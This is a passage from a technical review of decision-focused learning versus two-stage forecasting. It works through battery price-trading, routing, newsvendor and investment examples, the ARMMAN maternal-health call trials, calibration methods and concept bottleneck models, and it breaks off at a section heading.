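Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, give a general account of what decision-focused training leaves uncorrected. They compare the two gradients with respect to the forecast:

```
gradient of squared error (halved):  ĉ − c
gradient of regret:                  P (ĉ − c)
```

P is a matrix that removes the parts of the forecast error that do not affect the decision. It depends on the constraints that currently limit the decision and on the curvature of the objective. The result assumes that the objective is curved and that small changes in the forecast leave the same constraints in force.

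For example, suppose a company splits its vans between routes A and B, and congestion makes it worth using both. The true costs are (10, 12) and the forecast is (15, 18), so the errors are 5 and 6. These are a shared error of 5.5, plus −0.5 on A and +0.5 on B. Every van has to take one of the routes, so the shared error cannot affect the split, and P removes it. Training that adjusted the forecasts directly would end at (15.5, 17.5), where the gap between the routes is correct but both costs are still 5.5 too high.

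An error that does not matter for one decision may matter for another. Lee and colleagues trained models to find the shortest path across a grid, then swapped the start and the destination. The decision-focused models got much worse, while the model trained for accuracy held up best. It also held up best when the researchers changed a portfolio problem to allow bets on falling prices, but not when they reduced the capacity in a packing problem, perhaps because packing depends more on how the items rank than on their exact values. An overseer who plans to reuse a forecast under new constraints therefore can't rely on its good record under the old ones.

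*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) benchmarked ten decision-focused methods and two-stage training on a packing problem built from Irish electricity data. All the models made near-optimal decisions despite high prediction errors.

### A battery that trades on price forecasts

*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) simulates a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive on India's day-ahead market, which has a separate price for every 15 minutes. The battery stores up to 4 MWh, charges or discharges at up to 1 MW, and loses 15% of the energy it buys. It starts and ends each day empty. A model forecasts the next day's 96 prices, and a solver then finds the most profitable schedule for those prices.

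The overall level of prices hardly affects the schedule. If every price rises by Rs 1,000 per MWh, buying 1 MWh costs Rs 1,000 more and selling the 0.85 MWh left after losses brings in Rs 850 more, so the trade earns only Rs 150 less. For a battery with no losses, the profit would not change. Training on decisions therefore gives a lot of information about price differences within a day but very little about the price level.

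The little information SPO+ gives is also biased. It finds the best schedule for the actual prices plus twice the forecast error, which can exaggerate the differences between prices. In the Indian data, that schedule bought 5.25 MWh a day, compared with 5.04 for a schedule based on the actual prices. Raising all the forecasts discourages trading, so the average SPO+ loss was lowest when Mukherjee and Panda added Rs 573 to every price in an ordinary regression forecast. But this reduced the loss by only Rs 18.5 a day, out of about Rs 5,500.

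In practice, Mukherjee and Panda added a squared-error term to the loss, which should have kept the level nearly right. With the weight they chose for their basic SPO+ model, the best level was only Rs 34 above the accurate one. Training did not get that close. They retrained the model every 28 days and varied the number of training steps:

| Steps per retraining | Level error on training days (Rs per MWh) | Level error on new days (Rs per MWh) | First-year regret (Rs) |
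|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +311 | +2,449 | 660,000 |
| 500 | +125 | +1,184 | 488,000 |
| 2,000 | +63 | +606 | 462,000 |
| 5,000 | +28 | +427 | 458,000 |

With 150 training steps, the SPO+ model's forecasts for new days were on average Rs 2,449 too high, in a market where prices were capped at Rs 12,000. Stopping too early caused most of this error, since longer training largely removed it and took less than seven minutes on one processor core. The model was slow to follow changes in the market. In one run, as new data arrived between July and October 2022, the constant term of the regression fell from Rs 5,900 to Rs 1,200, while the SPO+ model's constant term fell only from Rs 6,000 to Rs 4,800.

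### A sensible correction that does harm

India's electricity regulator capped prices in this market at Rs 12,000 per MWh, then lowered the cap to Rs 10,000 from April 2023. If a model forecasts a price above the cap, an operator will naturally cut the forecast to the cap. This "clipping" always brings the forecast closer to the actual price, but it can still make the decision worse.

In a small example from Mukherjee and Panda, a battery with no energy losses can buy one unit in the first period and sell it in the second, at a total trading cost of 4. The actual prices are (5, 10), the forecast is (7, 14) and the cap is 10.

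| | Forecast | Mean squared error | Expected profit from trading | Decision | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | (7, 14) | (2² + 4²)/2 = 10 | 14 − 7 − 4 = 3 | Trade | 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 |
| After clipping | (7, 10) | (2² + 0²)/2 = 2 | 10 − 7 − 4 = −1 | Do not trade | 0 |

Both price forecasts were too high, but the gap between them was large enough to justify the trade. Clipping corrected one price and left the other too high, which shrank the gap from 7 to 3. The operator would have had no warning during training, because the SPO+ loss of the original forecast is zero.

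People can do the same damage with correct information. Suppose a dispatcher sees the route forecast (50, 90), knows that route B costs 12, and changes the forecast to (50, 12). The van then takes B and the company loses 2, because the original decision was good only as long as the two errors matched. Corrections can also make the final output worse in concept bottleneck models, which base that output on human-readable intermediate predictions.

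In the battery study, clipping was costly only when the forecast level was far too high. In the first year, the SPO+ model with 150 training steps had a regret of Rs 652,000 (averaged over two runs), compared with Rs 445,000 for the ordinary regression. Leaving the SPO+ forecasts unclipped reduced its regret to Rs 564,000. Replacing its average price for each day with the regression's reduced it to Rs 493,000, and clipping then made no difference. The wrong level and the clipping together account for about three quarters of the SPO+ model's extra regret.

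Most of the loss came on a few days. Clipping cost nothing when it affected up to 10% of a day's forecasts and almost nothing up to 25%, but between 25% and 50% it cost the equivalent of Rs 419,000 a year. The battery sells in only about 16 to 23 of the 96 quarter-hours in a day. If clipping sets more forecasts than that to the cap, the solver can no longer pick out the best times to sell.

### Comparison with ordinary forecasts

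Mukherjee and Panda compared five decision-focused models with four ordinary forecasts and an average of three of them. They used the year from July 2022 to choose settings and the next 1,158 days, up to August 2026, for testing. They trained each decision-focused model three times with different random seeds. They later added a test on 53 new days in September and October 2026, fixing the methods for it before computing any forecasts.

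The three forecasts in the average came from the regression, gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) and LASSO (a regression that drops unhelpful inputs). In the table, "anchored" means a model takes its average price for each day from the regression.

| Forecast | Yearly regret, 1,158 days (Rs) | Yearly regret, 53 new days (Rs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three ordinary forecasts | 243,000 | 290,000 |
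| LASSO | 271,000 | 290,000 |
| SPO+ neural network, anchored | 290,000 | 332,000 |
| Gradient boosting | 294,000 | 370,000 |
| SPO+ | 309,000 | 313,000 |
| SPO+ trained on clipped forecasts, anchored | 310,000 | 312,000 |
| SPO+ trained on clipped forecasts | 314,000 | 346,000 |
| Regression | 317,000 | 267,000 |
| Perturbed optimizer, anchored | 350,000 | 465,000 |
| Previous day's prices | 414,000 | 353,000 |

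Over the 1,158 days, the battery earned more with the average of ordinary forecasts than with any decision-focused model. It earned Rs 47,000 a year more than with the best of those models, the neural network (95% confidence interval Rs 34,000 to Rs 59,000). That is about 0.7% of the Rs 6.67 million that the battery would have earned with perfect forecasts. The average also earned more with all eight battery designs that Mukherjee and Panda tried. Neither choosing the decision-focused models' settings with hindsight nor training them for 2,000 steps changed the result.

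Drift had mostly disappeared by then, so it does not explain this result. The level error of the basic SPO+ model fell to about Rs 83 as more data accumulated. The average also beat each of the three forecasts it combines, so some of its advantage probably comes from averaging itself. The neural network did better than the regression it started from by Rs 28,000 a year.

The evidence for this average is weaker than it looks in the table. Mukherjee and Panda had chosen it in earlier work on the same data, so the long test favors the average, though it is fair to the decision-focused models. On the 53 new days, when 62% of prices were at the cap, the plain regression did best. Four of the five decision-focused models were significantly worse than the regression, but only the perturbed optimizer was significantly worse than the average. In a German market where prices never reached their limits,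 all three decision-focused models tested beat their starting regression, and the neural network's regret was not significantly different from the average's. Larger networks or other training methods might also do better. The study shows that a decision-focused model should have to beat several good ordinary forecasts and their average, as well as the regression it started from.

### Keeping the forecast close to the truth

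One remedy is a mixed loss, which adds a penalty for inaccurate forecasts:

```
mixed loss  =  SPO+ loss + λ × squared error
```

In the route example, any positive λ makes (10, 12) better than (50, 90). For the battery, Mukherjee and Panda prove that the penalty keeps the best level within a fixed distance of the accurate one, and that this distance shrinks as λ grows. But their results also show that a good minimum does not help if training stops before reaching it. The penalty must also apply to the forecast before clipping, because clipping makes every forecast above the cap equal to the cap, which leaves no gradient to bring it down. The SPO+ model trained on clipped forecasts drifted slightly further than the one trained on unclipped ones.

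λ is also hard to choose. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of the two losses on a budget allocation problem. The gradients often pointed in conflicting directions, and the accuracy gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, so with a fixed weight the accuracy loss can easily outweigh the decision loss. They instead scale both gradients to the same length and follow the direction halfway between them. In one version, they also gradually reduce the influence of accuracy during training. That reduction suits their aim of lower regret, but it is a poor fit for a system whose forecasts people will read, because by the end of training little keeps the forecasts accurate.

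Anchoring deals with the level directly. Engineers subtract the decision-focused model's average forecast for the day and add an average from a separate model trained for accuracy:

```
anchored forecast  =  forecast − its daily average + separate model's daily average
```

Decision-focused training then determines only how the forecast prices differ within the day, not their level. In the first year, anchoring reduced the regret of the SPO+ model trained on clipped forecasts from Rs 695,000 to Rs 486,000, and its level error from Rs 2,637 to Rs 344. Anchoring made little difference in later years, when the level was already nearly right. It can also make results worse if the separate model predicts the level less accurately. On the 53 new days, a rule that anchored the LASSO forecast to the regression on some days raised the forecast's regret by Rs 67,000 a year.

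Anchoring also corrects only the forecast's average. The route forecast (50, 90) has an average of 70, and the correct average is 11, so anchoring subtracts 59 from each number and gives (−9, 31). The average is now right and the van still takes route A, but the forecast cost of route A is negative. A designer who uses anchoring has to know which properties of the forecast the decision loss does not constrain, and correct each of them.

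Operators can also feed the unclipped forecast to the solver and show people the clipped one. This protects the schedule, but people no longer see the number used to make the decision, which defeats much of the purpose of having a forecast.

### Checking for drift

Before deployment, engineers can test which properties of a forecast their training controls. They add a constant to every forecast to test the level, or multiply every forecast by a constant to test the scale, and then recompute the training loss. If the loss barely changes, training does little to keep that property accurate. In the battery study, adding Rs 573 to every forecast price changed the SPO+ loss by about 0.3%.

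The simplest check on a trained model is its mean error, the average of forecast minus outcome. Engineers should calculate it on new data, because the battery model that was Rs 2,449 too high on new days was only Rs 311 too high on its training days. They should also calculate it separately for different periods. The basic SPO+ model's mean error over all four years was Rs 643, which doesn't show how bad the first year was. Each forecast quantity also needs its own check, because the route forecast (−9, 31) has errors of −19 and +19, which average to zero.

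Checking forecasts against plausible bounds catches other failures. No route has a negative cost, and no price in the Indian market can exceed the cap. Engineers should count violations before clipping the forecasts, because clipping removes them. In the first year, 8.5% of the battery model's forecasts were above the cap with 150 training steps, and 1.8% were with 5,000 steps. A forecast can be badly wrong and still fall within the bounds, so passing this check is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

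A calibration plot shows errors of scale that these checks can miss. Engineers sort past forecasts into groups of similar size and plot the average outcome in each group against the average forecast. If the forecasts are right on average at every size, the points lie on the diagonal. If the forecasts are all 20 too high, the points lie 20 below the diagonal. If they are all twice the true value, the points lie on a line with half the diagonal's slope.

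Researchers have also defined a decision-based check for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Tankala, 2025) explains that this check, called calibration decision loss, is the most that any user could gain by adjusting the probabilities before acting on them. It considers all possible users because a check on one decision can miss drift in the forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts 90% whenever the true probability is 60%. Someone who acts on anything above 50% loses nothing by trusting the forecast, but someone who should act only above 80% will act when she should not. Nobody can compute the full measure efficiently from past forecasts and outcomes alone, so the paper limits the adjustments to simpler families, some of which allow an efficient check.

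## Estimating how much performance separation costs

Separation can reduce performance in two ways. A designer gives up any gains from decision-focused learning by training the forecaster only for accuracy, and any gains from an end-to-end policy by requiring a forecast at all. Most of the theory and experiments measure the loss from separate training, which depends mainly on how much data there is and whether the forecasting model can represent the true relationship.

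### A small investment problem

An investor sees a number x and should invest only if the return will be positive. The returns at x = 0, 1 and 2 are −1, −1 and 5. She forecasts the return with a straight line fitted by least squares.

| Forecaster | Forecasts at x = 0, 1, 2 | Mean squared error | Invests at | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | −2, 1, 4 | 2 | x = 1 and 2 | 4 |
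| The same line lowered by 2 | −4, −1, 2 | 6 | x = 2 | 5 |
| Curve, 3x² − 3x − 1 | −1, −1, 5 | 0 | x = 2 | 5 |

No straight line passes through all three points. The least-squares line makes its largest error at x = 1, where it forecasts a gain and the investor takes a loss. Lowering the line by 2 removes the bad investment but triples the mean squared error, from 2 to 6. Lowering it by 1 would also remove the bad investment and raise the error only to 3, but the decision loss is zero in both cases.

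With the curve, the investor no longer has to choose between accuracy and profit. The two conflicted because the linear model was misspecified, fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. In practice, fitting the curve would usually take more data than fitting the line, because returns are noisy and the curve is a more flexible model.

### Why a correct model favours two-stage training

Two-stage training can lead to better decisions than decision-focused learning when the model class contains the true relationship (is well-specified). *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a broad range of problems with smooth, nonlinear expected costs, provided there is enough data. Two-stage training here means maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed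 data most probable. In the large-sample limit, two-stage training is no more likely than decision-focused learning to exceed any given amount of regret.

To see why, suppose the newsvendor shop's demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20, and the shop knows everything about the distribution except the mean. If it loses 3 per unit short and 1 per unit left over, the best order is the mean plus 13.5. A two-stage shop averages demand over n past days and adds 13.5. A decision-focused shop picks the mean whose order would have cost least on those days, so it orders the 75th percentile of past demand. Both methods approach the best order as n grows, but a sample percentile is noisier than a sample average. In the calculation below, 0.01589 is the density of demand at the 75th percentile.

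```
variance of the order, two-stage:         20² / n                         =  400 / n
variance of the order, decision-focused:  0.75 × 0.25 / (0.01589² × n)    ≈  743 / n

expected regret  ≈  ½ × (3 + 1) × 0.01589 × variance of the order
                 ≈  12.7 / n  for two-stage,  23.6 / n  for decision-focused
```

With 100 days of data, the expected regret per period is about 0.13 for the two-stage shop and 0.24 for the decision-focused shop. The two-stage shop uses the exact size of each day's demand, while the decision-focused shop ends up using little more than whether demand was above or below the order.

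The general proof uses the same two facts. First, regret grows with the square of the error in the parameters when the decision is close to the best one. Second, maximum likelihood estimates those parameters as precisely as any well-behaved method can in large samples, by the Cramér–Rao bound.

The paper also ranks a method that has no forecasting model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data. Of the methods compared, this is the closest to an end-to-end policy. It does worst when the other methods' forecasting model is well-specified and best when that model is misspecified.

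### When the model is slightly wrong

Under the 2023 theorem, any misspecification that affects the decision, however small, reverses the ranking when data is unlimited. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparison that depends on the degree of misspecification and the amount of data. This matters because no model is exactly right, so the 2023 theorem alone could lead a designer to conclude that decision-focused learning always wins.

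Suppose the shop's demand is not quite normal, and the true 75th percentile is b units above the one that the best-fitting normal distribution implies. Let e be the random error in the two-stage shop's order and e′ the random error in the decision-focused shop's order. Regret is then roughly proportional to:

```
two-stage:         (e − b)²  =  b² − 2be + e²
decision-focused:  e′²
```

The term b² stays the same however much data the shop collects, while 2be shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and e² in proportion to 1/n. Decision-focused learning removes the two larger terms, b² and 2be, because it directly estimates the percentile that the decision depends on. Elmachtoub and colleagues call this its "double benefit" and prove that, in general, decision-focused learning is never worse on these two terms. In other problems, it may still have some regret that more data can't remove, because no setting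 of the model gives the right decision. Two-stage training can do better only on the e² term, where e varies less than e′.

If the misspecification leaves the variances about the same, the two shops have equal expected regret when b² + 400/n = 743/n, which gives n = 343/b². If the normal model puts the percentile 2 units too low, decision-focused learning has lower expected regret after about 86 days. This takes 343 days if the model is 1 unit off, and about 8,600 days, or more than 23 years of daily sales, if it is 0.2 units off. A shop with a nearly correct model could therefore use two-stage training for as long as it operates without having higher expected regret than it would with decision-focused learning.

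A designer may also care about rare, large losses. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that when the model is only slightly wrong, two-stage training can make very large regrets less likely, even if decision-focused learning more often comes close to the best result the model allows. For regrets of intermediate size, they find no general ranking of the two methods.

### Faster learning in linear problems

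In the shop, both kinds of regret shrink at the same rate and differ by a constant factor. When costs are linear, as in choosing a route, the rates can also differ. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that two-stage training with a well-specified model can learn faster than end-to-end training.

Their result depends on how often the choice is close. A small forecast error changes a route only if two routes have nearly the same expected cost. Suppose the probability that the best option beats the next best by less than δ falls in proportion to δ to the power α, so that a larger α means fewer near-ties. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret are:

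```
two-stage:         n^( −(1 + α)/2 )
decision-focused:  n^( −(1 + α)/(2 + α) )
```

If nothing limits near-ties, α is 0 and both bounds are 1/√n, so worst-case analyses show no difference between the methods. In many ordinary problems α is 1, and the bounds become 1/n and 1/n^(2/3). The two-stage bound also requires that a model with a small average error have a small error at almost every input. Linear models and decision trees meet this requirement under suitable conditions.

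Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one unknown number, the threshold at which the best action changes. They simulated 500 datasets at each of a range of sizes, and regret fell in proportion to n^(−1.02) with two-stage training and n^(−0.669) with decision-focused learning. At those rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes about 10 times as much data with two-stage training and about 31 times as much with decision-focused learning. Decision-focused learning needs more data here because any two candidate thresholds between the same two neighbouring data points lead to the same decisions on all the training data, and so have the same decision loss. Their squared errors can still differ, because squared error depends on how far each forecast was from the outcome.

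Hu and colleagues also ask why anyone with a misspecified model should use decision-focused learning instead of training a policy directly. One reason is that passing a forecast through a solver always gives a decision that respects the constraints, such as a connected route. Another is that an overseer can still read the forecast, even if it is distorted.

### Comparisons in simulation

Comparisons made since the early papers on decision-focused learning show that its advantage depends greatly on which two-stage method is the baseline. The early papers presented it as the smart replacement for a naive two-stage method.

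Hu and colleagues tested this on routes across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 road segments, whose costs depended on five features through a fifth-degree polynomial. They used between 50 and 1,000 training examples and averaged the results over 50 datasets. They trained the decision-focused models on the SPO+ loss because the exact decision loss was too hard to minimise.

| Forecasting model | Lower regret | Size of the regret |
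|---|---|---|
| Linear model with the correct polynomial terms | Two-stage | Approaches zero |
| Linear model with only the five raw features | Decision-focused | Can remain high |
| Flexible kernel model | Two-stage | Slightly above the correct model's |

The middle row is the case that usually motivates decision-focused learning. But a designer starting there would have done better by switching to the flexible model and keeping two-stage training than by keeping the simple model and changing the loss. The kernel comparison is a little unfair to decision-focused learning, because the computation became so heavy with more than 500 examples that the researchers had to switch to an approximate training method. A designer with limited computing power would face the same difficulty.

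Designers who want a wider test can add their own two-stage models to the benchmark in the survey by Mandi and colleagues, which compares eleven decision-focused methods on seven problems and publishes the code and data. The benchmark covers only problems in which the unknown quantities affect the objective but not the constraints. When they affect the constraints, a bad forecast can produce a plan that is impossible to carry out, and the usual definition of regret does not apply to such a plan. The benchmark results may therefore be of little use for problems such as scheduling deliveries with uncertain vehicle capacity.

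Some recent gains from decision-focused learning depend on the type of forecast as well as the training. *Diffusion-DFL* (2025) reports that decision-focused learning beat two-stage training on all three of its tasks. In its portfolio task, however, a model that made a single forecast of each return earned 0.07%, while one that generated many possible returns earned nearly 4%. Both models were decision-focused, so the difference came from forecasting a distribution. The conventional two-stage methods in the comparison minimised squared error, which trains a model to predict an average. A designer who compared such a method with the 4% model would be changing both the loss and the type of forecast, and could wrongly attribute the whole gap to separation.

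The battery-trading study is a warning of the same kind, since there an average of three ordinary forecasts beat every decision-focused model.

### The maternal health trials

The best field evidence comes from India, where the non-profit ARMMAN sends automated health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening. Health workers can phone them to encourage them to continue, but can make only a few hundred calls a week.

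In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues describe a trial of two ways to choose which women to call. They believe it was the first real-world test of decision-focused learning. For each woman, a neural network forecast the chance that she would listen next week in each of four cases, depending on whether she had listened this week and whether a health worker phoned her. A planning method used these forecasts to score how much a call would help, and health workers called the women with the highest scores. Both versions used the same kind of network, but one was trained to predict listening accurately and the other to choose calls that would raise listening.

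The trial divided 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000. Two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks, and a control group received none. The researchers added up each group's weekly "engagement drops", which measure how far listening fell below its starting level. The total was 1,765 in the control group, 560 lower (about 31%) in the decision-focused group, and 181 lower (10%) in the two-stage group. Compared with the control group, the decision-focused group's reduction was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the two-stage group's was not (p = 0.48).

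These tests compare each method with making no calls, but the loss from separation is the difference between two-stage training and decision-focused learning, which is 379 drops. (*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the programme, mistakenly gives 560.) The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.084 drops per woman for a comparison of two groups. The observed difference is 0.126 per woman, so its p-value is roughly 0.13, and a 95% interval for the group runs from about 120 drops in favour of two-stage training to about 870 in favour of decision-focused learning. The best estimate is that decision-focused learning gives a substantial gain, but the trial was too small to rule out no gain. A trial would need about 10,500 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

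Other measurements support the decision-focused model. In the two weeks after a call, women it had chosen listened to each message 17 seconds longer than before, compared with 7 seconds for women chosen by the two-stage model, a significant difference. But these figures compare before-and-after changes in different groups of women, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

An earlier trial of 23,003 women over seven weeks gives another reason for caution. A similar two-stage system cut engagement drops by 32% compared with making no calls, while calling women in rotation cut them by 5%. The two-stage system thus did about as well as decision-focused learning did in the later trial. The trials covered different women and periods, so this doesn't show that the methods are equal. But results for one method can vary between trials by as much as the two methods differed within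 a trial.

The programme later used the decision-focused forecaster to choose many more women for calls, and the 2026 review reports better health behaviour among them. In interviews, 31% of women chosen for calls were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24% of similar women in a control group. The study had no two-stage group, so it is evidence that the calls helped, but it doesn't show whether decision-focused training contributed.

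The researchers also checked the forecasts against probabilities estimated from what the women did during the trial.

| | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, all women | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, women most worth calling | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Share of top-ranked women who were truly among those most worth calling | 41% | 22% |

Decision-focused learning nearly doubled the share of well-chosen calls, although its forecasts for the women who mattered most were only slightly more accurate. Its forecasts for women in general were worse, so a health worker who looked up a typical woman's chance of listening would have been misled more by this model.

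### Recovering the gain with a better forecaster

A designer who wants to keep an accurate forecast can often recover some of the gain by improving the forecaster, and the grid experiment suggests starting with a more flexible model. Two-stage training makes this easier because engineers can use any forecasting method, including methods like gradient boosting that are awkward to train through a solver. Forecasting the average is enough when the cost is linear in the unknown quantity, but the forecast should also include a distribution when the cost is nonlinear.

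The designer can also collect more data where the decision is in doubt. In the two-route example from Liu's tutorial, the cheaper route changes near x = 1, and the recorded values of x run from 0 to 8. Observations above 4 make the cost forecast more accurate but hardly affect the choice of route, so Liu recommends concentrating on values between 0 and 2. A flexible model can use the extra data without losing much accuracy elsewhere. A straight line would fit better near x = 1 but worse at higher values, distorting the forecast much as decision-focused learning does.

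### Decision calibration

Another approach is to leave the forecaster alone and correct the errors that affect decisions. Full calibration would be ideal, but when a forecast covers many outcomes at once, the data needed to calibrate it without harming its accuracy grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study a weaker condition called decision calibration:

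```
full calibration:      y − ŷ averages zero among cases with the same forecast ŷ
decision calibration:  y − ŷ averages zero among cases where the forecast
                       leads to the same action
```

Decision calibration requires only one check per action (for each outcome being forecast), however many different forecasts there are.

The least-squares investor fails this check. She invests at x = 1 and 2, where her forecasts add up to 5 and the returns add up to 4. Subtracting 0.5 from each of these two forecasts and adding 1 to the forecast at x = 0 gives forecasts of −1, 0.5 and 3.5 at x = 0, 1 and 2. These forecasts are decision-calibrated, and she now both expects and earns a profit of 4, but she still makes the bad investment at x = 1.

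Kiyani and colleagues prove that trusting decision-calibrated forecasts gives the best guaranteed result for someone who knows nothing else about their errors. If the investor refused to act on the forecast of 0.5, she might turn down the good investment, because returns of 5 and −1 would satisfy the same check as −1 and 5. The guarantee protects her from a shortfall in her expected total. To find the bad investment, she needs more information, such as a record of the returns each time the forecast was 0.5. Decision calibration is therefore a useful safeguard for a separate forecaster, but it doesn't necessarily provide the gains of decision-focused learning.

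### Cautious decisions

The investor can also keep the original forecasts and change her decision rule. Least squares with a constant term guarantees that, on the training data, the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Suppose she knows this, knows that returns lie between −5 and 5, and can invest any fraction of her money. The returns consistent with her forecasts of −2, 1 and 4 are then:

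```
possible returns:  −2 + t,   1 − 2t,   4 + t      for some t from −2 to 1

invest fully at x = 1 and 2:          profit = 5 − t,  which is 4 at worst
invest half at x = 1, fully at x = 2: profit = 4.5,    whatever t is
```

The actual returns correspond to t = 1, so she earns 4 if she trusts the forecasts and 4.5 if she uses the cautious rule, which recovers half of the lost profit without changing the forecasts.

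Kiyani and colleagues show how to compute such a rule in general. Their method finds the least favourable outcomes the calibration guarantee allows and chooses the best response to them. In this example those outcomes are −1.5, 0 and 4.5 (t = 0.5). At a return of 0 the investor would be indifferent, but investing half protects her whether t is higher or lower.

Researchers tested a cautious rule, which bases decisions on a pessimistic version of the forecast, using a small neural network trained for squared error on two datasets. The rule did better than trusting the original forecasts when the data shifted in ways that preserved the guarantee, and slightly worse when the data didn't shift. Designers can show an overseer both the original and pessimistic forecasts, so the overseer can also see how cautious the decision was.

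### One forecaster for several objectives

Omniprediction, introduced earlier as a way to leave the choice of loss open, also limits how much performance separation can sacrifice. If its comparison class includes the decision-focused models a designer is considering, the separate forecaster can perform worse than any of them by at most a small margin ε, on any loss it covers.

In the investment problem, suppose the comparison class consists of straight lines and investors pay different fees. The best line for an investor who pays no fee may be a poor one for an investor who pays 3. An omnipredictor has to perform as well as the best line for each investor, as the curve does, but it need not be a straight line itself.

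The guarantee is relative to the comparison class, so if every model in that class is poor, the omnipredictor may be poor too. The efficient method of Okoroafor and colleagues is for yes-or-no outcomes, and a routing problem with hundreds of uncertain travel times is much harder. Decision calibration may be more practical when the designer knows who will use the forecasts, because one forecaster can be decision-calibrated for many users at once, as Kiyani and colleagues point out.

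### Pricing separation in a particular system

These results don't establish how much performance a new system would lose by separating prediction from decision, so its designers have to measure the loss. They should first build strong two-stage baselines. These should include several types of model, at least one of them flexible, an average of the best few, and a forecast of the full distribution if the costs are nonlinear. Then they can train decision-focused versions, and an end-to-end policy if they would consider using one. They should give all the systems the same data and tune them with similar effort. If the decision problem is slow to solve and has linear costs, they can use Wan and Liu's solver-free method to train a decision-focused version with little compute.

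Three differences are worth reporting separately.

| Difference in regret | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Current two-stage system minus best two-stage system | Improvement available with separation intact |
| Best two-stage system minus best decision-focused system | Cost of separate training |
| Best system with a forecast minus best end-to-end policy | Cost of requiring a forecast |

The designers should choose models and settings on one period and measure regret on a later one. If they use the test data to pick the best of twenty decision-focused models, that model's apparent advantage will be partly luck. They should also train each model with several random seeds.

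Comparing two systems on the same days makes the calculation simple, because the cost of the best possible decision cancels out:

```
regret of A − regret of B  =  [C(a_A, y) − C(a*, y)] − [C(a_B, y) − C(a*, y)]
                           =  C(a_A, y) − C(a_B, y)
```

Here a_A and a_B are the two systems' actions and a* is the best action in hindsight. Suppose that over 400 days the two-stage system costs an average of $12 a day more, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of $150. The standard error is 150/√400 = $7.50, so the 95% interval runs from about −$3 to $27. If the average stayed at $12, the interval would exclude zero after about 600 days in total. These calculations assume that the days are independent. If bad days come in runs, the designers can resample whole weeks to get a more accurate interval.

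An average can hide a serious risk. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of route A, which always takes 30 minutes, and route B, which takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 on the tenth. Route B's average regret is 3 minutes and route A's is 9, but B's regret is 30 minutes on the worst tenth of days, while A's never exceeds 10. The designers should therefore also compare regret on the worst 10% of days.

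Even tail regret may be the wrong measure for an ambulance service. Suppose B instead takes 40 minutes on ordinary days and 5 on the tenth. Route A now has the worse tail regret, 25 minutes compared with 10, because B is much faster on the tenth day. But A never takes more than 30 minutes, so a service that has to avoid late arrivals should compare the longest journey times.

Past data is enough for this comparison if the designers can calculate the result each action would have had. They can do that for routes with recorded travel times, but not for health workers' calls, because nobody knows how a woman who wasn't called would have responded. In such cases the designers need a randomised trial that has a group for each training method and is large enough to compare those groups with each other.

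Finally, the designers should change the objective without retraining and measure regret again. They can use changes they expect, such as a new fee, a higher shortage cost or a closed road. Suppose the investor must now pay a fee of 3 each time she invests, so she invests only if the forecast is above 3.

| Fee | Profit with least-squares line | Profit with lowered line | Best possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
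| 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The lowered line forecasts a return of 2 at x = 2, so the investor turns down an investment that would have earned 2 after the fee. The least-squares line forecasts 4, so she would accept the investment if she used that line. If the probability of the fee is p, her expected profit is 4 − 2p with the least-squares line and 5 − 5p with the lowered one, so the more accurate forecast is more profitable when p is above one third. Retraining for the new fee would restore the decision-focused model's profit, so the designers should also record how long retraining takes and what the system would lose in the meantime.

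## Letting people correct intermediate predictions

A manager might correct the demand forecast for shops near a cancelled festival. Whether the orders improve depends on how the rest of the system uses her number. Researchers have studied this question most closely in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict features that people have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then give a final answer, such as the bird's species. A person who spots a wrong feature can correct it, and the model then recomputes its answer.

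The final answer is usually a classification or a grade, with no costs or constraints attached, so this research is evidence about decisions only by analogy. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) is more directly relevant because it applies the same design to agents that choose actions. It tests them by replacing their feature estimates with the true values.

### Three ways to train

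*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compares three ways to train such a model. Let x be an input, c its true features, and y the right answer. Let f be the part of the model that predicts the features from x, and h the part that turns features into an answer.

```
independent:  fit f to predict c from x;  fit h to predict y from c
sequential:   fit f to predict c from x;  then fit h to predict y from f(x)
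joint:        fit f and h together to minimise
              error of h(f(x))  +  λ × error of f(x)
```

The joint loss has the same form as the mixed loss for decision-focused learning, and λ again sets the weight on the accuracy of the intermediate predictions. The model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network as λ approaches zero and behaves like a sequential model when λ is very large.

In independent training, h learns from true features but receives predicted ones once the model is in use. This puts it at a disadvantage until somebody corrects the predictions. In sequential and joint training, h learns from the predictions and adapts to their usual errors.

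### Knee X-rays and birds

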